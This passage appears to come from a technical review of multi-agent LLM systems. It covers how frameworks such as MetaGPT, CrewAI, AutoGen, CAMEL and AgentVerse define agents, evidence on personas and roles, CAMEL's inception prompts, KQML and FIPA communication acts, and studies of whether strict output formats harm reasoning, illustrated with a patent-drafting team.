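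Heng tested this with 40 tasks in which agents matched terms across several classification schemes. A single agent that saw all the material left no contradictions. When separate agents each handled one pair of schemes, 9 of the 40 combined results contained a contradiction that no pairwise check detected. Checking the whole network allowed the agents to remove all nine, but they deleted 47 matches to do so, and the average accuracy score fell from 0.796 to 0.774. If all the material fits into one context, it is simpler to give it to one agent.

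### Recorded lineage

When an object changes after it is saved, the team needs a record of where each object came from to know what to redo. Even a perfect check when the object is saved doesn't provide this. *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of record. Prompt lineage records the text that led to a response, and execution lineage records which step ran with which inputs. Artifact lineage records which objects exist now, what they replaced and what depends on them. A client that receives two novelty-check memos through A2A would need artifact lineage to know that the second replaces the first.

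Rosen and Rosen use execution lineage to decide which work to repeat. Each step in their graph declares its inputs and publishes one official output, and later steps can use only what they have declared. The program gives each step *v* an identity:

*k*ᵥ = *h*(*σ*ᵥ, *x*ᵥ, {*k*ᵤ : *u* directly precedes *v*})

Here *σ*ᵥ is the specification of the step, *x*ᵥ stands for its inputs, and *h* is a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint. If the identity is unchanged, the program reuses the stored output; otherwise it reruns the step and every step that depends on it.

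This handles the chemist's late discovery in the patent example. When the user adds the compound's older name to the inputs of task 1, the identities of tasks 1, 3 and 4 change, so the program runs those tasks again. The identity of task 2 stays the same, so the team keeps the Evidence Summary. However, the method can repeat work unnecessarily. If the user adds an irrelevant document to the Earlier Patents, tasks 3 and 4 run again even if the new Novelty Memo is identical to the old one, because the identity depends on how the memo was produced, not on its text.

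Rosen and Rosen tested the method on a memo about whether a health system should offer more appointments by video or phone. They made two kinds of update and ran each three times with GPT-5.2. The first update was about staff recruitment, which was irrelevant to the memo. With the graph, the memo stayed unchanged in all three runs. A model given the old memo, the current sources and a request for an update rewrote the memo every time and twice added the irrelevant material. When also told what had changed, the model added the material all three times.

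The second update added a budget constraint to an intermediate document. Every system included the constraint in the final memo, but only the graph kept the other documents fully consistent with it. The graph took 74 seconds, compared with 31 to 39 for the alternatives.

The sample is very small, and the comparison favors the graph system, which received the dependencies and a list of the steps to repeat, while the other systems did not. The experiment therefore shows that this information is useful, but not that a model with the same information in its prompt would fail. A reader of the final memo alone would have noticed no difference after the budget update. The inconsistency would matter at the next revision if an agent started from an intermediate document that still reflected the old criteria. Rosen and Rosen did not test a series of revisions.

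## How agents are defined and chosen

So far, the chemist, the patent agent and the clinical scientist in the patent plan are little more than job titles. A working agent needs more than that. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, define an agent as a combination of six parts:

*a* = (*R*, *Y*, *P*, *S*, *T*, *f*)

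*R* is the agent's role, *Y* its objectives, *P* its planning mechanism, *S* its stored knowledge and *T* its tools. The reasoning function *f*, which is the model in an LLM agent, turns what the agent observes and remembers into actions.

### What a definition contains

The five frameworks use different fields for the role and objectives, and they differ in what else a developer can attach to an agent:

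| Framework | Text that describes the agent | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Name, profile (the job), goal, constraints | Skills, starting context |
| CrewAI | Role, goal, backstory | Model, tools |
| AutoGen | System prompt | Source of replies (model, person, tools or a mixture), amount of human input |
| CAMEL | Two paired roles, user and assistant, with a shared task | Model, tools |
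| AgentVerse | Expert description that a recruiter agent writes | Model, tools |

In MetaGPT (Hong et al.), an agent's skills depend on its role. The product manager can search the web, and the engineer can run code. An agent's subscriptions to the message pool also depend on its profile, so changing the profile can change what the agent reads.

CrewAI's backstory briefly describes the agent's experience or character. The patent team's chemist, for example, might have spent twenty years developing medicines. CrewAI attaches tools directly to agents, so an agent needs one model call to request a tool and another to read the result. Orogat and colleagues had four agents plan a four-day trip from Boston to New York for $500. The CrewAI version took seven calls and 2,677 input tokens (the word fragments a model reads). A LangGraph version ran the tools as separate steps of the graph and took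 four calls and 138 tokens.

AutoGen defines agents most broadly. Its "conversable agent" is anything that can exchange messages with other agents, and a model, a person or a tool can produce its replies. The assistant and the user proxy are two ready-made versions. A developer can set how often the program asks a person for input, and the person can skip a turn. A real chemist could therefore join the patent team, and the other agents would message the chemist just as they would a model. When Wu and colleagues had the program always ask for human input, the system solved some difficult mathematics problems that it could not solve alone.

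CAMEL defines its original agents in pairs. The agent in the user role gives instructions, and the agent in the assistant role carries them out. In the trading-bot demonstration, the stock trader is the user and the programmer is the assistant. The two differ in authority as well as expertise, because the trader decides what the programmer should do next.

### Descriptions and abilities

A role description changes only the prompt. If the chemist agent and the clinical scientist agent use the same model, tools and files, they have access to the same chemistry knowledge. A database of compounds or a model trained specially on chemistry would give the chemist agent an ability that the clinical scientist agent lacks.

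Orogat and colleagues tested this difference with GPT-4o-mini, which wrote machine-learning programs for five datasets. They compared job titles, a procedure based on how data scientists work, and a tool that reports what a dataset contains. The table gives the F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 100, for the four datasets that involved sorting items into classes:

| What the agent received | WiFi | EU-IT | Yelp | Volkert |
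|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 37.3 | 35.0 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| Title "Data Scientist" | 37.3 | 34.8 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| Expert procedure, no role | 67.0 | 36.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| Expert procedure and title | 66.7 | 40.3 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Data tool, no role | 62.0 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 64.6 |

The title made almost no difference, and neither did three others. The procedure, which is also just text in the prompt, helped a great deal on three datasets. It therefore matters whether the text only names an expert or explains how the expert works. A developer could put a procedure in a CrewAI backstory or a MetaGPT constraint, but wouldn't know to do so from the field names.

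The tool improved results on WiFi but worsened them on EU-IT, where Orogat and colleagues think the extra information led the model toward data it could not use well. They ran each configuration only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

An agent may also ignore a tool. In another version of the trip planner, GPT-4o-mini never called the search tool when the prompt presented it as optional, and failed to produce a valid plan. It called the tool when the prompt named the tool as the way to get prices. Claude Opus 5 called the tool with both prompts.

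### Evidence on personas

A persona is a description of the kind of person, often an expert, that a model should answer as. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested 12 personas on six models, some of them small and old. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a small model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when given a mathematician's persona.

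Personas did better on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests. Long personas raised the scores in five of eight categories, including writing and extracting information, and lowered them in coding, mathematics and humanities. On one benchmark, a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests that models refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona strengthens behavior, such as tone and format, that models learn from training to follow instructions, but can interfere with recalling facts.

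Some of the gains from personas may come from how an answer is presented. Hu and colleagues note that the science persona added no knowledge but made answers more structured, which suited the model that graded them. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four kinds of prompt on 1,140 questions with 38 expert roles. Overall quality changed little, but style changed substantially. Personas did best when the model had to give advice, as in medicine and psychology.

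*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) had somewhat more favorable results: expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference. But irrelevant details in a persona could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points, and the remedies tested worked only for the largest models. This is a reason to be cautious with a backstory field, which encourages developers to add details unrelated to the task.

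For the patent team, a persona could make the clinical scientist's summary read like a clinical summary, but it would be a poor substitute for the trial data or for a rule defining adequate evidence.

### Three ways to form a team

In some systems, developers write the agents themselves. MetaGPT's software company uses the same roles for every request, while CrewAI and AutoGen developers usually write their own agents for each application. Developers can give each agent suitable tools and test the team before anyone relies on it, but they have to know in advance which kinds of expertise the work needs.

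A program can instead select agents from a pool of profiles by matching them to each task, as AgentCoord does when it assigns agents from its board. A model can read the profiles and choose one, or the program can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and pick the profile whose embedding is closest to the task's. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* found that a hybrid search chose roles better than embeddings alone, but the better choices did not remove the drawbacks of personas.

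Hu and colleagues object that this selection method assumes every expert persona helps in its own field. They trained a system, PRISM, to decide first whether a persona is likely to help. If not, the model answers without one. A pool of agents for the patent team would also need a way to return no match. Otherwise, a task on manufacturing costs would still go to the chemist, the patent agent or the clinical scientist, even though none of them is suited to it.

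The Contract Net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, matches agents to tasks through bidding. A manager announces a task, the agents that could do it submit bids, and the manager awards it to the best bidder. Because the agents judge their own suitability, they can take account of things the manager doesn't know, such as how busy they are. With LLM agents, a bid is only as reliable as the model's assessment of itself. If the bidders share a model and tools and differ only in their titles, the manager also has little basis for choosing between them.

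**Generated for the goal.** Chen and colleagues wanted AgentVerse to handle goals that nobody had planned for, so they made recruitment part of the run. Given a goal *g*, the recruiter *M*ᵣ writes a set of expert descriptions, and each description becomes the prompt of one agent in the group *M*:

*M* = *M*ᵣ(*g*)

For the patent application, the recruiter might first create a chemist and a patent lawyer. If the evaluator objects that the application doesn't explain how to make the compound, the recruiter could add an expert in chemical manufacturing. That expert would still be the same model with a new description, so it would have to rely on information already available to the model unless the program also supplied data on manufacturing.

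In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the goal was to advise on building a hydrogen storage station in Ohio. A single agent suggested finding a good location, while the recruited group recommended testing the soil to make sure the tanks would be stable. However, the single agent's first answer covered more topics, and one example can't show whether the group's more detailed advice came from the agents' descriptions or from the additional discussion.

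Agents can also choose their own roles. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026), 16 agents worked in a fixed order. Each agent read the finished work of those before it, then picked a role or sat out. A judge model scored their results 12% to 14% higher than those of teams whose coordinator assigned the roles. This held for Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. But the agents under a coordinator worked in parallel and could not see each other's output, so the difference may come from what the agents read rather than who chose the roles.

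Another of Dochkina's tests, with eight agents, compared free and fixed roles more directly. Free roles raised the score by 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and lowered it by 9.6% for GLM-5. A weaker model may benefit from a role that someone else chose.

### The results from 2023

The early frameworks came with evidence that specialized teams worked better. Hong and colleagues removed roles from MetaGPT on two software tasks and had people rate whether the resulting programs ran, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (flawlessly):

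| Roles | Executability | Corrections by a person | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1.0 | 10 | $0.915 |
| Engineer, product manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | $1.059 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.204 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | $1.251 |
| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.385 |

The full team's programs ran flawlessly and cost about 50% more than those the engineer wrote alone. The roles seem to depend on each other. Adding the architect raised the rating by half a point without a project manager and by two points with one, probably because the project manager divides the architect's design into tasks.

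In MetaGPT, however, removing a role also removes the document that role writes. Without the architect, the engineer has no list of files and no definitions of how the parts connect. The team also makes fewer model calls. The experiment therefore can't show whether the software improved because of the specialist or because of the written design. A fairer test would have a single agent write all the documents in the same order. The size of the effect is also very uncertain because the experiment used only two tasks.

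Chen and colleagues' comparison of a plain model, a single agent in the AgentVerse procedure ("solo") and a group covered a wider range of tasks:

| Task | GPT-3.5 plain | GPT-3.5 solo | GPT-3.5 group | GPT-4 plain | GPT-4 solo | GPT-4 group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81.6 | 81.1 | 85.1 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 96.8 |
| Creative writing | 76.6 | 93.6 | 92.3 | 95.9 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Mathematics | 80.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 95.2 |
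| Logic puzzles | not reported | not reported | not reported | 59.5 | 64.0 | 66.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 73.8 | 74.4 | 75.6 | 83.5 | 87.2 | 89.0 |

They write that the solo and group versions "consistently outperform" the plain model on the first four tasks. This is nearly true, but the solo version did slightly worse on conversation with GPT-3.5, and the group version only tied on mathematics with GPT-4.

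The evidence for using several agents is weaker. With GPT-3.5, the group did worse than the solo agent on two of the three general tasks, and with GPT-4 it did worse on mathematics. The largest gain in the table, 17 points on creative writing, came from putting a single GPT-3.5 agent through the procedure, and adding more agents slightly reduced that gain. The solo agent also had a recruited expert description, so these figures measure the effect of extra agents and provide little evidence about the effect of roles.

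On the tool tasks, the group completed nine of ten and the single agent completed three. This much larger lead adds little support to this argument, because the single agent used a different method, ReAct, on those tasks.

### Later tests of roles

In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) removed the roles from a team of three agents. With roles, the team had a Planner that broke down a problem, an Executor that solved it and a Reviewer that decided whether to submit the answer. An evaluator with access to the correct solution then accepted the answer or returned a hint, and the team could try again within a limit of six rounds. In the version without roles, all three agents received the same prompt, with instructions to continue their joint work on the problem, give their current best answer and mark whether it was ready to submit.

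The role prompts divided the work. In the first round on competition mathematics, all three agents gave their own final answer at most 12% of the time with roles and at least 84% of the time without them, partly because the shared prompt asked for one. But this division did not make the first submitted answer more accurate. Accuracy was about the same with and without roles for gemma-4 and Llama-3.3, and five percentage points higher without roles for gpt-oss.

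The teams differed more after a wrong first answer. With gemma-4, the team without roles eventually corrected 61% of its failures, while the team with roles corrected 22%. The Reviewer often refused to submit, so its team received fewer hints. In 84 of 316 failed cases, it never submitted during the six rounds. Yang and colleagues then kept the role prompts but had the program submit an answer every round. On a sample of 400 problems, the correction rate rose from 20% to 61%.

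A role can therefore matter a great deal by giving an agent control over a decision, even if the role's description adds no skill. The result doesn't mean that teams should drop their reviewers, because wrong answers carried no penalty here and the evaluator was well informed. A cautious reviewer would be more useful to a patent team, which can't repeatedly file drafts with a patent office to find out what is wrong with them.

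*Agents that Matter* (2026) also separates an agent's function from its description. It removed agents from several kinds of team and estimated their contributions with Shapley values, which average an agent's effect over different combinations of agents. Removal lowered success in 91% of cases. The most important agents were those that coordinated the team or had abilities the others lacked. On a programming benchmark, removing the coder lowered success by more than 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 in two of the team designs, but improving the coder's prompt raised it by only 0.02 to 0.03. Like MetaGPT's ablation, the removal test shows that a team needs an agent to do each essential job, but not that the agent needs a carefully written persona.

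Some evidence suggests that roles do matter. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) used the model GPT-oss-20B to test AgentDropout, which learns how to arrange a team of agents. Giving the agents roles from the wrong subject area usually hurt performance more than giving them the wrong connections. The exception was a set of questions that required combining several facts, where the wrong connections did more harm and lowered the score by 5.4 points. This fits with the other results if an unsuitable role can mislead a model even when a suitable one adds little.

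### Later tests of extra agents

Newer studies mostly cast doubt on whether additional agents improve answers to self-contained questions. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined nine published studies and found that multi-agent systems scored on average 3.2 percentage points below a single pass by one model, and 4.2 points below single-agent methods that used repeated samples or a matched budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that one agent did as well as or better than several when both had the same number of tokens for reasoning. The choice of framework also often makes little difference. Rasheed, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks*, ran 22 frameworks under the same conditions, and 12 of them had average accuracies between 74.6% and 75.9%.

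Very large teams can leave many agents with nothing to do. Using GPT-4.1-mini on simple tasks, Dochkina found no significant difference in quality between teams of 64 and 256 agents. About 45% of the agents in the larger team chose not to take part. However, scores were already around 0.96 out of 1, so a larger team had little room to do better.

Better models may also reduce the need for a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) cites earlier work in which the advantage of multi-agent systems shrank as the underlying models improved, but it treats the question of when coordination helps as open.

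The strongest case for extra agents concerns long tasks. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million steps without an error by giving each agent a single step. The paper models a trade-off in which an agent that continues for a long time performs worse than a fresh one, but each handover to a fresh agent also loses something. If every agent does only one step, splitting the work is better beyond a certain length only if the loss from continuing with the same agent eventually exceeds the loss from one handover. The advantage comes from the fresh context, so the agents could all have the same role.

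## How instructions lead to actions

A role or backstory has an effect only when a program gives it to a model along with something to do. In the patent plan, for example, the second action of task 3 is the chemist's review of the draft claims. The program first assembles the context, starting with the chemist's system prompt, which is the same at every step. It then adds the task description, the instruction for this action, the Lab Notebook and the latest message, which contains the patent agent's draft. The model then runs in the usual loop, where it may call tools, for example to search for a compound in a database, until it writes a message, such as an objection to claim 1. The program records the message, and the next agent takes its turn.

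A message can also trigger an action if the program looks for particular words. Wu and colleagues built a question-answering system in which one agent retrieves passages from documents and another answers from them. The second agent has a plain-English instruction to reply "UPDATE CONTEXT" if the passages don't contain the answer. When the program finds this phrase in a reply, the first agent retrieves more passages. If the second agent's model fails to detect that the answer is missing, no new search happens.

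### CAMEL's inception prompting

In Li and colleagues' role-playing method, people write instructions only at the start. Once the task specifier has produced a concrete task, the two agents prompt each other until the conversation ends, so people have to anticipate what could go wrong when they write the agents' system prompts.

The assistant's prompt addresses the model as "you" and refers to the other agent as "I", as if the user agent had written it. It contains the task, both roles and these rules:

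- Never flip roles or give the user instructions.
- Answer each instruction with a specific solution, preferably with examples.
- Decline an instruction that is impossible, immoral or illegal, and explain why.
- Begin each reply with "Solution:" and end it with "Next request."

The user agent's prompt largely mirrors this one. The agent must give one instruction at a time, written as two lines. The first begins "Instruction:" and gives a task or question. The second begins "Input:" and gives any context the assistant needs, or "None" if there is none. The agent may not ask questions or add anything else. When it judges the task complete, it must reply with only a special end-of-task marker.

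In the trading-bot demonstration, the stock trader first instructs the programmer to install the Python libraries the bot needs, and gives no input with the instruction. The programmer names three libraries, gives the commands to install them and writes "Next request." The trader then instructs the programmer to import the libraries.

Li and colleagues describe the exchange with three formulas. *I*ₜ is the instruction at turn *t*, *S*ₜ is the solution, and *M*ₜ is the conversation so far:

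*M*ₜ = {(*I*₀, *S*₀), ..., (*I*ₜ, *S*ₜ)}

*I*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*M*ₜ)

*S*ₜ₊₁ = *A*(*M*ₜ, *I*ₜ₊₁)

The user agent *U* writes each instruction based on the conversation so far, so it plans during the conversation. The assistant *A* answers based on that conversation and the new instruction. Because each call includes the whole conversation so far, the total number of tokens processed grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length.

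The rules respond to four failures. In role flipping, the assistant starts giving instructions and the user agent follows them. Sometimes the assistant repeats an instruction instead of carrying it out, or gives what Li and colleagues call a "flake reply", which promises action, as in "I will do something", but contains no work. The agents can also enter an endless loop of thanks and goodbyes. In some cases, their messages mentioned the loop, but it still continued.

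The program enforces some of the rules in code. It ends the conversation when the user agent gives no instruction for three rounds, the assistant gives an instruction, the end-of-task marker appears, either agent reaches the model's token limit, or the conversation reaches 40 messages. The message limit ensures that the conversation ends even if both agents ignore their prompts. None of these conditions detects a vague solution that starts with the required word.

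Li and colleagues still list all four failures as challenges in their analysis of the generated conversations, so the prompts probably reduced the failures without eliminating them. CAMEL-AI keeps the main rules in the current software, and its documentation still advises developers to watch for infinite loops.

To evaluate the method, Li and colleagues took 100 tasks from a collection of 25,000 conversations on general subjects and 100 programming tasks. Two GPT-3.5 agents worked on each task, and GPT-4 condensed their conversation into a single solution. Judges then compared it with an answer that GPT-3.5 had written in one attempt:

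| Tasks | Judge | CAMEL better | Single answer better | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | People (453 votes) | 76.3% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| General | GPT-4 | 73.0% | 23.0% | 4.0% |
| Programming | GPT-4 | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% |

People and GPT-4 agreed closely on how often CAMEL won. But the comparison favors CAMEL because GPT-4, a stronger model, wrote the final version of its solutions and could have corrected mistakes or made the solutions clearer. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 because it could process longer conversations and a summary would hide from the judges which solution came from the agents. The agents also used many more model calls than the single answer did. The results are good evidence for the whole procedure, but we can't tell from them how much the wording of the two prompts contributed.

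### What counts as an action

In a CAMEL conversation, an action is easy to identify: it is one instruction or one solution. Other frameworks draw the boundaries differently:

| System | One action | What triggers it | What the program records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | A run of an agent's reply function | An incoming message | The reply |
| MetaGPT | A named step with its own prompt and output format | The arrival of the documents it needs | A document in the message pool |
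| AgentVerse | Part of a decision that the group has made | The end of the discussion | A new state of the work |
| Most current tool-using agents | A tool call | The model's output | The function's result |

In AutoGen, an agent's reply looks the same to the other agents whether it comes from a model, a tool or a person. If an agent consults another agent before it replies, what appears to be one action may involve dozens of model calls, and a developer has to inspect those calls to find an error.

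A MetaGPT action is often large too. In Hong and colleagues' simulated software company, the architect's step produces a full system design. If the design contains a mistake, the document alone doesn't show where in the architect's work it arose.

In AgentVerse, agents discuss what to do, reach a group decision and then carry it out. Proposals and objections affect the agents' actions only through that decision. Some agents may take part in the discussion but not in carrying out the decision. In a demonstration in the computer game Minecraft, three agents divide up the work of making a bookshelf, and each then does its own part.

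Pan and colleagues define an action as the smallest observable unit of an agent's behavior, and the tool call fits this definition best. It has a name, a set of values and a recorded result, so a program can check or block it before it takes effect. In the patent team, for instance, the software could require a person's approval before any call to a function that files an application. A message in which one agent persuades another to narrow a claim without good reason is also an action and may do as much harm, but it would be much harder to write a rule that catches it.

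### Two ways for a group to decide

Chen and colleagues' two discussion structures are fixed patterns of such messages. In the horizontal structure, each agent *m* in the group *M* shares and refines its own decision *a*ₘ, and a function *f* combines them:

*A* = *f*({*a*ₘ : *m* ∈ *M*})

In AgentCoord's terms, this is a series of "propose" actions followed by one "finalize" action. The function *f* might summarize the proposals or combine them in another way, such as a vote, and the choice can change the result. Suppose the chemist drafts claims to a single compound for two diseases, and the clinical scientist drafts claims to a family of compounds for one disease. Each draft is too broad in one respect. A vote would select one draft and keep its error. A summary could claim one compound for one disease, which would be correct, or a family of compounds for two diseases, which would be worse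 than either draft. The formula doesn't specify how *f* combines the proposals, and if *f* is a model, that depends on another instruction.

In the vertical structure, one agent (the solver) writes a first version *d*₀ and revises it in response to the reviewers' comments. After *k* revisions, the decision is the last version:

*A* = *d*ₖ

This formula describes a proposal, *k* rounds of critique and improvement, and a final delivery. Task 3 of the patent plan follows this pattern with *k* = 1. There is no merging function, because the solver decides what to do with each comment. The formula is the same whether the reviewers agreed or ran out of rounds. A program that passes only *A* to the next task loses the information that a reviewer still objected.

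Chen and colleagues illustrate the value of reviewers with a calculator program that GPT-4 agents wrote in Python. A single agent and a group both produced a working calculator. The group's version also had color-coded buttons and keyboard input, which came from comments by an interface designer and the evaluator, and it handled errors better thanks to a software tester. This single example shows how different reviewers can draw attention to different parts of the same draft.

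### Labels for the purpose of a message

AgentCoord's labels, such as "propose" and "critique", resemble the "performatives" of older agent communication languages. A performative is the part of a message that identifies the act the sender is performing. These languages drew on speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that treats an utterance as something a speaker does, such as asking or promising.

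The first widely used language of this kind was KQML, which came out of a knowledge-sharing project that the US defense research agency DARPA began around 1990. *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999) gives an example in which an agent called joe asks a server for the price of IBM shares. Joe's message has the performative "ask-one", and the server's reply has the performative "tell" and gives the price as 14. Other fields identify the sender, the receiver, the language of the content, the set of terms it uses and the question that the reply answers. Software can deliver the message without interpreting its content.

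*The KQML Language* lists other reserved performatives, including "subscribe" and "advertise". An agent uses "advertise" to announce which messages it is willing to handle. Developers could add performatives or leave some out, but they had to implement any reserved ones they used in the standard way.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, later developed a similar language with a formal definition for each act. The standard that FIPA (2002) published has 22 acts. For agent *i* to inform agent *j* of a statement *φ*, this condition must hold:

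*Bᵢφ* ∧ ¬*Bᵢ*(*Bifⱼφ* ∨ *Uifⱼφ*)

*Bᵢφ* means that *i* believes *φ*. *Bifⱼφ* means that *j* believes *φ* is either true or false, and *Uifⱼφ* means that *j* is uncertain about it. So the sender *i* must believe the statement and must not think that the receiver *j* already has a view on it. The intended effect is *Bⱼφ*, that the receiver comes to believe the statement. FIPA doesn't guarantee this effect, because it depends on how much the receiver trusts the sender.

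Even the labels that look alike have different meanings. In AgentCoord, an agent that proposes something offers material for the task, such as a draft claim, while in FIPA's language it offers to perform an action on certain conditions. In one FIPA example, an agent proposes to sell 50 boxes of plums for $5. If the other agent accepts and the conditions are met, the seller will intend to make the sale. AgentCoord's label, which Pan and colleagues define in a single phrase, involves no such commitment.

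The formal definitions were difficult to use in practice. Under one definition of KQML's "tell", the sender had to know that the receiver wanted the information, so an agent could not use it to volunteer information. The suggested fix was a separate performative, "proactive-tell". FIPA's "inform" has no such requirement, so an exact translation between "tell" and "inform" was impossible. Labrou and colleagues also point out that the logics behind the definitions often could not be computed efficiently, or at all. Programmers were therefore likely to follow their own intuition about what each performative meant, and nobody had a satisfactory way to test whether an agent conformed to the definitions. In general, different implementations of KQML could not work together.

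The same problem would arise with LLM agents. A program can check that a critique follows a proposal, but it can't reliably check that the critic believes the critique. Labrou and colleagues noted that many developers were turning to "conversations", which are agreed sequences of messages for a task such as an auction. These depend only on what agents visibly do. AgentCoord's task processes and CAMEL's alternating turns take the same approach.

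FIPA's "not-understood" act would still be useful to the patent team. An agent sends it to report that it could not interpret a message and has done nothing in response. Every agent that conforms to the standard must support it. AgentCoord's four types include no equivalent, so an agent has no obvious way to ask for an instruction to be clarified.

### What a complete schema leaves open

The chemist might well need clarification, even though every field of the action is filled. The instruction is to identify each claim that covers compounds beyond what the lab work supports. Suppose claim 1 covers a family of 40 similar compounds. The lab made three of them and tested two, and both worked. One reader might say that the lab work supports only the two successful compounds. Another might accept the third because it is so similar, or even the whole family. The schema accepts any of these readings,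 although they would lead to very different patents.

A developer could add an example to the instruction: "The claim covers all salts of the compound, but the lab made only the sodium salt. Report the other salts as unsupported." This shows how the developer would judge one case and what a good objection looks like. It doesn't show what to do about a compound that the lab made but never tested. The model may also copy incidental features of the example and concentrate on salts.

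A checklist would divide the judgment into smaller questions. For each compound in a claim, the chemist would have to check whether the lab made it, whether the lab tested it, and whether the test succeeded. This settles the case of the third compound, as long as the instruction also states that a "no" to any question makes the compound unsupported. The patent agent can then see which answer led to an objection. But a checklist covers only what its author thought of. If an impurity caused one of the successful results, the chemist could answer "yes" to every question and still approve a bad claim.

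The developer could also have the chemist report each problem through a tool with a typed signature, which defines the values that the function accepts:

*report_problem(claim: whole number, compound: text, reason: "not made", "not tested" or "test failed")*

A program can reject a report that has no claim number or gives a reason that is not on the list. It can also sort the reports by claim before the patent agent starts revising. But the signature doesn't determine when the chemist should call the function. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a guide to running such models, warns that constraining a model's output to a fixed grammar did not change which function it selected.

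The type can even cause an error. If the lab tested a compound and the result was inconclusive, the chemist has to pick one of the three reasons even though none fits. Adding "other", with a text field for an explanation, would avoid this but allow some free text again.

### Whether strict formats harm reasoning

Typed outputs may also make a model reason less well, because it has to follow a format. Developers can get structured output by describing the format in the prompt or by enforcing it with constrained decoding. A model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Under constrained decoding, the program removes the tokens that would break the format and picks from the rest.

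The debate began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), which tested simple formats with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) summarizes the result as a 10–30% loss in reasoning performance under strict formats. One explanation is that a format can force the model to answer before it has finished reasoning.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the effect of requesting an output format in the prompt separately from the effect of enforcing it in the decoder. They tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic problems and on writing, with four output formats. On the reasoning problems, all six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost accuracy on average. Describing the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy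 by another 1.6. The loss is not inevitable, since three newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano) had slightly higher average accuracy when the prompt requested a format.

However, Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found a large loss for one of the same models, Claude Haiku 4.5. On the hardest level of a set of competition problems, it scored 88.7% in free text and 52.5% in JSON, a common format of named fields. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% both ways. Fan's JSON prompt required fields for the known values, the approach and a check of every step. A prose prompt that required the same information reduced Haiku's score only to 80.7%, so most of the loss came from the format, not the longer instructions.

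Fan traced much of Haiku's loss to answers that ran out of space. Lee and colleagues saw no loss with Haiku, perhaps because they used different prompts and problems. Lack of space doesn't explain every loss, since GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 28 points even when Fan gave it four times as much space and no answer was cut off. Fan concludes that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's capacity when a problem is near the limit of what the model can solve. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, also lost about five points on harder competition problems, though this was a difference of only seven answers out of 133.

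In the most worrying result for agent systems, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 10% when Fan forced it to submit its answer through a function. The model usually wrote only the values for the function, without working through the problem first. When the function was optional, the model used it on only eight of 100 problems and scored 57% overall. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and models that reason before writing their visible output should be less vulnerable.

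Constrained decoding can also help. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove this for the case where the prompt, the required format and the model's reasoning stay the same. Let *P*(*y*) be the probability that the model writes the correct answer *y*, and let *Z*ₜ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step *t* on the way to *y*. The probability under the constraint is:

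*P_C*(*y*) = *P*(*y*) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × ... × *Z_T*)

No *Z*ₜ is greater than 1, so the probability of the correct answer can't fall. Suppose the chemist's model would write the correct reason, "not tested", with a probability of 0.6, and something outside the list with a probability of 0.2. If the first token determines the choice, removing the invalid options raises the probability of the correct reason to 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75.

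The proof requires the correct answer to be among the permitted ones, and it isn't when the lab's result was inconclusive. The proof also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error. This makes sense if a program has to read the answer, but it means some of the gain may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Lee and colleagues tried to give credit for correct answers in any format, so the two studies measure somewhat different things.

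In experiments with eleven open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding matched or beat free decoding when the prompt and format were the same. Ruling out invalid answers, such as text where the answer must be a number, raised accuracy by up to 17.4%. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports the opposite for three models. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with Qwen3-8B, 4.4 with gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 with Llama-3.1-8B. The theorem doesn't rule out such losses, because a constraint that applies while the model is still reasoning can change the reasoning. Developers therefore have to test their particular model and format.

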